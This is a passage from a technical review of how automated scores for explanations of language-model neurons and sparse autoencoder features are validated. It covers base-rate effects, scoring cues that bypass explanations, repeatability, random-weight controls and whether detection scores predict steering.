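Top-and-random correlation fails for a different reason. The team's version uses 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones, so extra labels can lower the score only if at least one of them lands among the 25 random inputs. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − b)²⁵, which closely matches the team's simulations:

| Base rate | Probability of at least one extra label | How often the score fell |
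|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The fault here is in the sample, not the formula.

### A good detector of a rare event can still be mostly wrong

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study how well people and instruments detect things, has another measure, called d′ ("d-prime"). It isn't among the 18 measures above. It is the gap between the normal scores of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate,

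d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share x of the area to its left. The underlying model assumes that every context gives the detector some amount of evidence. On inactive contexts, the evidence follows a normal curve. On active ones, it follows the same curve shifted up by d′ standard deviations. The detector reports activity whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold changes H and F but leaves d′ alone, so d′ describes how well the detector separates the two groups, wherever somebody sets the threshold.

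Take an explanation with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The normal scores are 0.842 and −1.645, so d′ is 2.49. Balanced accuracy is 0.875, and the model implies an AUROC of 0.96. These look like good results. But if the feature is active in 1 context out of 10,000, precision is

0.0001 · 0.80 / (0.0001 · 0.80 + 0.9999 · 0.05) ≈ 0.0016

or 0.16 percent. Only about one in 626 predictions of activity is right.

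A stricter threshold doesn't help much. Under the same model, raising the threshold until half of the predictions are right lowers the hit rate to about 1.4 percent. Keeping the hit rate at 0.80 with a precision of 50 percent requires a false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent, which corresponds to a d′ of 4.6 and an AUROC of about 0.9995. For a feature this rare, an AUROC of 0.96 can belong to a nearly useless explanation and one of 0.9995 to an explanation that is right half the time. (The exact figures depend on the normal curves being accurate far out in their tails, which is a strong assumption.)

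Changes in a small false-alarm rate affect d′ more than balanced accuracy. Doubling the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 percent lowers d′ by 0.18 and balanced accuracy by 0.00005. But small false-alarm rates are hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, a test with 100 inactive passages will find no false alarms about nine times in ten, and the calculated d′ will then be infinite.

### Detection and simulation share a weakness

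Simulation scoring favors recall over precision when it uses top-and-random samples, as its critics said. Detection scoring on balanced sets has the same weakness, because it also relies on a small number of random passages to reveal false alarms. Correlation, the formula behind simulation scoring, easily passes both checks when researchers compute it on the full distribution of inputs.

The detection score that Kurochkin and colleagues use is a typical case, with up to 64 active and 64 inactive examples. An explanation that wrongly accepts 1 percent of inactive passages has a 53 percent chance of getting through 64 of them without a false alarm. Yet with a hit rate of 0.80 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its precision is only 0.8 percent. (The active examples also come only from the stronger half of the feature's activations, so the test can miss failures on weak ones too.)

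Switching to a measure that passed the checks doesn't solve the problem if the sample is still balanced. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, the explanation with doubled labels has an F1 of 0.99995 on a balanced set, the same as its balanced accuracy.

The harmonic mean that Wang and colleagues use doesn't solve this problem either. Oikarinen and colleagues tried harmonic means of several pairs of measures. A pair usually passed both checks if one measure could detect explanations that are too narrow and the other could detect those that are too broad, but if both measures had the same weakness, so did their harmonic mean. Wang and colleagues' score combines the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. Doubling the labels leaves the hit rate at 1 and lowers the correct-rejection rate to 1 − F, which is a very small drop for a rare feature.

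### Measuring false alarms better

A defender of detection scoring can fairly reply that the false-alarm rate on random text is a real property of an explanation, and that nobody has to treat balanced accuracy as precision, as long as researchers report both error rates. Readers can then calculate precision for any base rate, but a useful estimate requires knowing the false-alarm rate to within roughly the size of the base rate.

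False alarms are much easier to find by testing hard negatives, which are inactive passages that resemble the explained concept. In an invented example, 1 inactive passage in 1,000 is a hard negative. The explanation wrongly matches 40 percent of these and no other inactive passages, so its overall false-alarm rate is 0.04 percent. A sample of 100 random inactive passages has a 96 percent chance of containing no false alarms, while a sample of 50 hard negatives would contain about 20 on average. The overall rate can then be estimated by weighting each group's false-alarm rate by how common the group is in natural text. With a hit rate of 0.80 and a base rate of 0.01 percent, the explanation's precision is 17 percent.

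That calculation assumes that the explanation never accepts an ordinary passage. If the researcher has checked 100 ordinary passages and found no false alarms, the actual false-alarm rate on such passages could still be as high as 3 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval), and precision would then be 0.3 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 passages with no false alarms. A small set of hard negatives can show that an explanation is too broad, but finding no false alarms on that set is only weak evidence that the explanation is narrow enough.

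Reweighting can also make full-distribution correlation affordable. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues did this for image models in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). They estimated that having three people check every image in their dataset against one explanation would cost about $600. So they used a cheap model to guess which images fit the explanation, and mostly sampled the images that seemed likely to contribute most to the correlation, based on the guess and the neuron's activation. They then corrected for the uneven sampling by giving an image a tenth of the weight if the method picks it ten times as often as uniform sampling would. The result still estimates the correlation over all images, but it needed only about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for a similar error. For text, a small embedding model might be able to supply the guesses.

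The team scored 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations for $720. The best method, which picks a concept to fit a neuron's whole range of activations, had an average correlation of only 0.19. Two newer methods that use large language models averaged 0.12, no better than one of the older methods. The team suspects that their explanations are too specific because they cover only the strongest activations.

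However, labeling mistakes can overwhelm full-distribution measures. The crowd workers in this study were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If 50 images out of 50,000 show a concept, a worker with that error rate will mark about 44 of them, along with about 6,500 images that don't show it. The team used Bayes' rule to combine several workers' votes. If an image starts with a 1 percent chance of showing the concept, two positive votes raise it to only 31 percent.

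Language models make mistakes as scorers too. Suppose an explanation is perfect, but the scorer wrongly accepts 1 percent of inactive passages. At a base rate of 0.01 percent, the measured correlation will be about 0.10 and the measured precision about 1 percent. Balanced accuracy will be 0.995, much closer to the score a perfect explanation deserves. The best argument for balanced tests is that, on natural text, even a careful scorer can make so many mistakes relative to the number of real activations that the score mostly reflects the scorer's errors.

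### Units whose meanings are known

The meaning of some units follows from how the network was built. In a network that classifies images, each unit in the final layer stands for one class, and in GPT-2 each output unit stands for one token. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures in ten settings, using such units and others they had trained to detect named concepts. They paired every unit with its correct explanation and many incorrect ones, scored the pairs, and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. They summarized each measure's ranking with AUPRC, where 1 means every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one and random guessing gives roughly 0.

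| Measure under test | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes | ImageNet classes and broader categories | GPT-2, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Hit rate | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
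| Correlation on a top-and-random sample | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The two ImageNet columns show that the choice of measure matters when some of the wrong explanations are too broad or too narrow. In one column, the only candidates are the 1,000 classes, so the wrong explanations describe different things, and every measure in the table identifies the right ones almost perfectly. The other column adds broader categories, both as units and as candidate explanations. There, the score for hit rate drops to 0.08 and the score for top-and-random correlation drops to 0.44.

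The two versions of correlation use the same formula on different inputs, so comparing them shows the effect of the inputs alone. The average is 0.88 on the full data and 0.66 on a top-and-random sample. The choice between F1 and balanced accuracy matters far less. F1 averages 0.81 and balanced accuracy averages 0.80, though balanced accuracy does slightly better on GPT-2.

Balanced accuracy probably does this well because the team had labels for every input. When an explanation is too broad, balanced accuracy may fall only slightly, but with complete labels even a slight fall can be enough to rank two explanations correctly. With a few hundred sampled passages, noise would hide the difference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for testing on the full distribution than for any particular formula.

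Two other results affect the choice among the measures that passed. In the three settings where another model supplied the labels, AUPRC came first and correlation second. This matters because explanations of language-model features usually depend on a model's labels too. Cosine similarity averaged 0.87, nearly as high as correlation, but it can fail when a constant is added to the activations. When the team added 1 to every activation of one group of units, which doesn't change where they are most active, its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the mean first.

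Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this experiment because final-layer units may differ systematically from the hidden units that researchers want to explain. None of the units were SAE features. For GPT-2, each explanation was a single common token, so no scorer had to interpret a vague phrase. Every unit also had one correct explanation among the candidates, whereas a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that is close to correct.

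### Synthetic features

*SynthSAEBench* comes closer to real SAEs by using artificial data with 16,384 known features, each a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and many can occur only when a more general one is present, just as "golden retriever" would require "dog". The researchers train SAEs with 4,096 features on this data, match each SAE feature to a true one, and compare when the two are active. The true feature's name would be the ideal label, so the comparison gives an idea of how well even a perfectly worded explanation could predict when an SAE feature is active.

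None of the SAE designs had an average F1 much above 0.88. Raising the number of active features per input from 15 to 45 raised the ideal label's precision and lowered its hit rate. (The paper uses the two terms the other way round.) A feature in a denser SAE fires more often both when its true feature is present and when it is absent. Low precision or a low hit rate in a real test can therefore come from how sparse the SAE is, even if the explanation is as good as possible.

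F1 also fell for every design when the researchers made activation strengths vary more. Weak activations of a true feature then became hard to distinguish from the noise that other features' overlapping directions create. This may be one reason explanations of real features fit weak activations less well.

Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974, so the data contains information that the SAEs fail to recover. About 2 percent of these classifiers' positive predictions were wrong and they missed about 3 percent of the occurrences, yet their average AUROC was 0.9999 and their accuracy 0.9998. AUROC therefore leaves little room to score a better classifier higher.

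The synthetic data contains no text, so it can't be used to test explanations directly, as Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench. SAEBench is a standard set of tests for SAEs that includes an automated interpretability score based on the method of Paulo and colleagues, and Chanin could still check whether that score is repeatable. Five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds gave an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. An average over many features can be this stable even if individual features' scores are as noisy as van der Ben and colleagues found. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design three times each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance, and the automated interpretability score, despite its stability, wasn't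 one of them.

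## Checking whether the scores measure the explanation at all

The checks in the previous section mostly assumed that someone can tell whether an explanation fits a passage. A language model makes that judgment, using test items that a program assembled from a limited sample of text. The model, the program and the sample can each raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Researchers have tested for these effects by giving scorers the wrong explanations, answering the test items with no explanation, repeating the procedure, and scoring features of networks with random weights.

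### Giving the scorer the wrong explanation

The simplest check is to shuffle the explanations so that the scorer gets one for a different feature. If the scores stay high, the scorer isn't using the explanation. Paulo and colleagues' scorer passed this check, as randomly assigned explanations scored 0.51 on detection and fuzzing.

Xupeng Chen's *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* applies the same control to several other tests. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The detection score in the table is balanced accuracy, and the simulation scores are correlations.

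| Test | Scorer | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, 50 GPT-2 features | Jev | 0.803 | 0.504 |
| Simulation, 49 GPT-2 features | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Simulation, 49 GPT-2 features | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Simulation, 400 neurons from OpenAI's study | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |

Both scorers clearly use the explanations. The control can also identify scorers that don't. Two open models of the same type as Jev averaged 0.012 and 0.000 on the 400 neurons, no better than with shuffled explanations, so a low score from either would not be evidence that an explanation is bad.

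Passing this control shows only that the right explanation works better than a wrong one. It doesn't show how well a scorer could do on the same items with no explanation, and a wrong explanation can be worse than none. For example, a scorer looking for Arabic script will reject every passage about football, including the ones that activate a football feature.

### Answering the test without an explanation

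To check whether the scores measure the explanation at all, Chen wrote explanation-free rules, which ignore both the explanation and the text and answer each item from how the program built it. The first set of items came from fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, in which a scorer decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. The sample covered 1,001 runs on 500 random features of a GPT-2 SAE.

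In 91.3 percent of the active passages, the strongest activation is on the center token, the ninth of 17. The program marks every token that reaches 30 percent of the passage's highest activation, so it nearly always marks the center token. In the inactive passages it marks randomly chosen tokens, but it resets its random number generator each time, so it keeps choosing the same positions, which almost never include the center. The rule "yes if the center token is marked" has a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that scored these runs averaged 0.838, with 0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B.

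The number of marks also reveals whether a passage is active. In each inactive passage, the program marks as many tokens as are active in the average active passage, rounded up. But in active passages it marks only tokens above the 30 percent cutoff, so they have fewer marks, 1.9 on average compared with 3.6. A rule that classifies a passage as active whenever its number of marks differs from the fixed number in the inactive passages scores 0.969.

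Other versions of the test have other cues:

| Fuzzing items | Rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 (500 features) | Center token marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B (12 features) | Center token marked | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current software, GPT-2 (50 features) | 25th token not marked | 0.978 | – |
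| | Number of marks | 0.944 | – |

The Gemma passages are 127 tokens long and can have their strongest activation anywhere, which removes the position cue but not the count cue. EleutherAI's current software no longer centers passages by default, but it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every inactive passage and in only 4.3 percent of active ones. Chen also noticed that this software draws the explainer's examples and the test passages with the same random seed, so the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 active test passages for every feature.

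A short formula gives the best score that any rule based on the marks alone can reach:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ · (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how differently the program marks active and inactive passages. It is 0 if both groups get the same patterns of marks equally often, and 1 if they never share a pattern. For a rule to score 0.979, TV must be at least 0.958, so the two groups have almost no patterns in common.

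Detection avoids these particular cues because it shows passages without marks. Simulation has no marks either, but a simulator can still score well without using the explanation if the passages are centered. Predicting 1 on the center token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732 on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages. On a smaller set of these features, Jev scored 0.478 with the real explanations and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386.

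### The right passage or the right token

OpenAI's top-and-random test sets have a different cue, because the published files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. Chen sampled 400 neurons and predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for all other tokens. This rule had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the passages, so it can't have used this cue. But the result shows that a method can score this high without any information about which token the neuron fires on.

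A pooled correlation can be split into a part that comes from ranking tokens correctly within passages and a part that comes from telling strong passages from weak ones:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's mean from both, and r_b is the correlation between the passage means, weighted by passage length. η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

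A prediction that is constant within each passage has η̂ = 1, so the first term disappears and the score is r_b · η, which can't exceed η. In the OpenAI data, η averages 0.288, so only about 8 percent of the variance lies between passages. A predictor that assigned every token its passage's mean would still score well above GPT-4.

Two invented simulators show how this can mislead. Suppose η is 0.3. The first simulator gives every token in a passage the same value and ranks the passages fairly well, with r_b = 0.8, so it scores 0.24. The second has some ability to pick out tokens, with r_w = 0.2, r_b = 0.5 and η̂ = 0.3, and scores 0.182 + 0.045, or about 0.23. The first scores higher, although it can't show which word a neuron responds to.

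Chen found a similar pattern when comparing two real simulators on these neurons. Jev's ordinary correlation averaged 0.197 and GPT-4's averaged 0.160, but 0.027 of the 0.037 gap came from differences between passages and only 0.010 from differences between tokens within them. Jev had no lead when rank correlation was used instead.

### Whether the cues change any conclusions

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens its program marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from public code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. The stored activations determine the marks in active passages and the number of marks in inactive ones, so only the positions of the marks in inactive passages depend on the inference. If those positions were random, the center token would be marked in about a fifth of inactive passages (3.6 marks on 17 tokens), and the center rule would score 0.880, still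 above 0.838. But it would beat the language models on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule doesn't use positions, so it would still score 0.969.

Language models don't necessarily take these shortcuts. A scorer that had discovered the center cue should have done better than 0.838. In a sample of 50 features, each of three scorers judged just 16 items on which the center cue gave the wrong answer. They accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 active passages whose center had no mark, and rejected all five inactive passages whose center had one. That suggests they weren't following the center cue, though 16 items is very few. They may have partly relied on the number of marks, since their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where counting works well (a rank correlation of about 0.3).

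Chen also tested whether the position cue changes the ranking of features, and set the criterion in advance. Jev simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on new passages without the position cue. The cue would count as harmful if Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages correlated more strongly with the center rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the new passages. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the center rule's scores and 0.73 with the new scores, so the cue didn't count as harmful. But the test could have missed a moderate reordering. In trials on artificial rankings, it never detected harm until the cue contributed about 60 percent of the mix.

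The level of the scores did fall, from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The new passages are also longer and include more random text, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. Either way, score levels from different sets of items are not comparable.

The cues cause more trouble for anybody who trains a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from explanations and Neuronpedia passages, and it scored 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83 percent of that. The model trained with explanations scored 0.193 on passages without the position cue.

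### Removing the cues

The position cue is easy to remove. Chen cut new 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation fell at a random point. On these passages, predicting activity at the center scored 0.003, and the best single position for all features, chosen afterwards, scored 0.015. Most of Jev's 0.331 came from ranking tokens within passages (0.285), so it was using the explanations to find the right words. The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B is weaker, because its 0.194 is close to the 0.171 that a rule can reach by using the true activations to choose the best position for each feature.

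Joining several short passages into a long one looked like an easier repair, but it failed because it moves the strong activations to the center of each piece, and a rule given the positions of the pieces scores 0.496. Recomputing activations also requires including the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Without it, the SAE treats the first real word as an extreme outlier, and the activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 with it.

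For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each inactive passage the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen active one. Both groups would then have the same patterns equally often, TV would be 0, and any rule based on marks alone would average 0.5. Nobody has tested items built this way. For simulation, researchers can report the within-passage part of the correlation separately. They can also report the best explanation-free rule's score next to every scorer's, which takes almost no compute because the rules don't require a language model.

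### Scoring the same feature again

A small test is still imprecise after cues are removed. Chen compared the existing explanations of the 49 features, usually two per feature, using ten passages each. The best-scoring explanation differed between the two halves of a test set for 25 to 31 percent of the features, compared with about half if the choices were random.

The earlier repeatability figures from van der Ben and colleagues are intraclass correlations (ICCs):

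ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much scores vary when the same feature is scored repeatedly. If the standard deviation is 0.1 both within and between features, the ICC is 0.5, and half the variance in a list of scores is noise. The team treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature differ more than scores of different features.

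The full results cover changes to four parts of the procedure:

- the collection of text (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of passages, with each of five draws taking ten from a feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

The fourth score in the table is purity, taken from *FADE*. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

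| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection is the steadiest score mainly because it holds up when the explainer or the wording changes. Fuzzing is below 0.5 in every row, including the last one, although a paraphrase shouldn't affect a score that measures meaning. (The other scores may look a little too good in that row, because Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases and also did the scoring.)

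No score survives a new draw of passages, and on this measure fuzzing actually does better than detection. The size of the test is probably a large part of the problem. If the errors in different draws are independent, averaging m draws raises an ICC of R to

mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

Detection on Pythia-160M would need 14 draws, or 140 active passages per feature, to reach 0.75. On Apertus-8B it would need about 40 draws. The detection scores of Paulo and colleagues use 100 active passages per feature, so they should be much more repeatable than these.

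The simulation results are harder to interpret. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over all features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. With 239 features, chance should move that average by only about 0.02, so something must have shifted most features in a draw in the same direction. A shift shared by all features lowers this version of the ICC without changing any rankings. Van der Ben and colleagues also describe the score as a correlation over tokens, but in the simulation prompt they print, they ask for one number per passage. Their result may therefore not apply to simulation as OpenAI ran it.

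The rankings were also unstable, which a shared shift can't explain. The team compared the top k features under two conditions by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Two random lists from a pool of N features would give about k / (2N − k), which is 0.02 for top-ten lists from 250 features. The lift is the observed value divided by this chance value. When only the wording changed, the top-ten lists for simulation and detection on Apertus-8B had a lift of more than 40, meaning that about nine of the ten features stayed the same. When the draw changed, the lift for simulation, detection and purity was near or below 1 on both models, so the lists overlapped no more than chance would predict.

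Low repeatability across collections of text sometimes reflects differences in the text rather than a problem with the scores, since a feature may have a clear meaning in code and hardly ever fire on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 both consist largely of general web text, and their top-ten lists for simulation still had a lift below 1.

A feature's simulation score can vary widely even when its explanation barely changes, so comparing explanations doesn't reveal the problem. For one Pythia-160M feature, five draws produced nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. The test passages must have caused the variation in the simulation score.

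This matters for papers that use these scores to compare SAE designs, because for every score on both models, the choices in the scoring procedure together accounted for more variation than the differences among three SAE designs. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest rescoring with several draws before reaching conclusions, and being cautious if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. They used a single scorer and one layer of each model, so scores may be more or less stable in other setups.

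### Explaining a network with random weights

A score could be repeatable and depend on the explanation but still reflect little of what the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* using null models, which lack whatever the method is supposed to find. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

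| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized | All weights, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix preserved |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | The vector for each token, which changes every time the token occurs |

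For each SAE, the team had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 random features and score the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, the ROC curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. On the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, so the overlap doesn't occur in every setting.

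The features help explain the result. One feature of the untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes. A feature of a re-randomized version fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find features for particular tokens. A scorer can easily check an explanation that names the token.

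Some simple algebra shows why random weights don't destroy this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the z's equal to zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions change, but the same few z's are active. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which Heap and colleagues studied in small artificial networks. They found some evidence that random networks preserve sparse structure and some that these networks add to it, but did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

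Explanations of features in random networks may still be good. "The word trainers" may predict very well when that feature fires, in which case it deserves a high score as a detector. But a high average score isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. As the team points out, the overlap also doesn't show that trained models have no learned features.

The control also helps rule out the possibility that Llama relied on the marking cues described above. Heap and colleagues based their scoring on EleutherAI's software, which had those cues when Chen examined it in 2026. If their version had the same cues and Llama had relied on them, the control should have scored well too, since the cues don't depend on what the feature responds to. The control scored near chance, which suggests that Llama based its answers on the text.

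To separate the trained model from the random ones, the team measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest passages. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers. In random ones it stayed low, and features with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still had explanations that scored well. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a feature that fires on random tokens also has high entropy, but together with the score it separates the models better than the score alone.

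Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. One version had a fixed random decoder, so the feature directions couldn't change during training. Another had a fixed random encoder, which largely determines where each feature fires. In a third, each feature direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

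The third version is less random than it sounds, because training can still change its directions considerably. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. With the fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn when the feature should fire. The fixed encoder is the strictest test of an explanation score, because training can change only the activation threshold and what the feature contributes to the reconstruction.

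### Testing features without writing explanations

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) leaves out the explanation, so bad wording can't lower a feature's score. An evaluator sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, all from the same activation decile, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The evaluator has to find the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

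The two authors did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent with the strongest passages. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found mostly the same features easy, and its scores correlated closely with theirs (0.84) but were usually lower.

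| Correlation with | Intruder test, people | Intruder test, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing (F1) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Detection (F1) | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Comparing passages with a small embedding model | 0.48 | 0.51 |

So explanation-based scores partly reflect how easily people can see a pattern in the feature's passages. Fuzzing agrees with the intruder test more closely than detection does, perhaps because fuzzing and the intruder test both highlight individual tokens. But with only 56 features, the 95 percent interval for agreement with people's intruder results runs from about 0.52 to 0.81 for fuzzing and from 0.27 to 0.67 for detection, so the order could be due to chance. The highlighting may also make the intruder too easy to find, because the program highlights random tokens in it, and these may look out of place whatever the feature responds to.

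Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activate the feature but one comes from a different decile. If most features had a single meaning and were either on or off, the deciles would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20 percent. Llama 3.1 70B found a passage from the weakest decile among four from the strongest 51 percent of the time, but found a strong passage among four weak ones only about 13 percent of the time. Strong passages seem to share a pattern that a weak one doesn't fit, while weak passages seem to have too little in common for a strong one to stand out.

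The intruder test can show whether a poor explanation is worth rewriting. If people easily find the intruder but the explanation scores badly on fuzzing, the feature has a recognizable pattern that the explainer failed to find or describe. The test wouldn't solve the problem of random networks, because anyone could spot the one passage in which "trainers" isn't highlighted.

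## Steering experiments: do good detection scores pick features that change behaviour?

People often look up a feature by its label because they want to steer with it. To make a model write about baseball, for example, they might look for a feature labeled "baseball", preferably one with a good detection score. But that score only measures how well the label predicts which text the feature fires on. Several studies have tested whether it also predicts how the model's output changes when someone turns the feature up.

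### How AxBench scores steering

To steer with an SAE feature, a researcher picks a layer and changes the model's internal state x there while the model writes:

x′ = x + s·m·d

Here d is the feature's direction, taken from the SAE's decoder, and m is the feature's highest recorded activation. The steering factor s sets the steering strength. If s is too low, steering has no visible effect, and if it is too high, the model starts repeating itself.

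The standard test of steering comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For every concept, they steered the model while it answered ten ordinary instructions, and tried 14 steering factors. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the answer includes the concept (C), whether it follows the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

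3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the three grades is zero. An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, and so does an answer that mentions nothing else and ignores the instruction. The team chose the best steering factor on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

AxBench also tests how well each method detects the concept in text. This test reverses this report's convention by treating the method as the predictor and the concept as the truth. The table gives averages over the four layers.

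| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean state with the concept minus mean state without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature with the best detection AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for detection only (linear probe) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

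Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept in 144 training examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The three directions computed from labeled examples have detection scores within 0.004 of each other, but the best at steering is more than five times as effective as the worst.

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs aren't competitive for steering, though they partly blamed Neuronpedia's labels. A feature labelled "baseball" can't steer well toward baseball if the label is wrong.

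### Why a detector need not be a lever

An SAE feature has two separate sets of weights. The encoder decides when the feature fires, through something like f(x) = max(0, w·x + b). Steering uses only the decoder direction d. For a small push of size a, the change in some output y, such as the log-probability of the word "baseball", is about

Δy ≈ a · (g·d)

where g is the gradient of y, which describes how y responds to small changes in x. A detection score depends on w, b and the text. The steering effect depends on d and on what the later layers do with it. Training ties w and d together loosely, since the SAE has to rebuild the same state that it reads, but nothing in training ties either of them to g.

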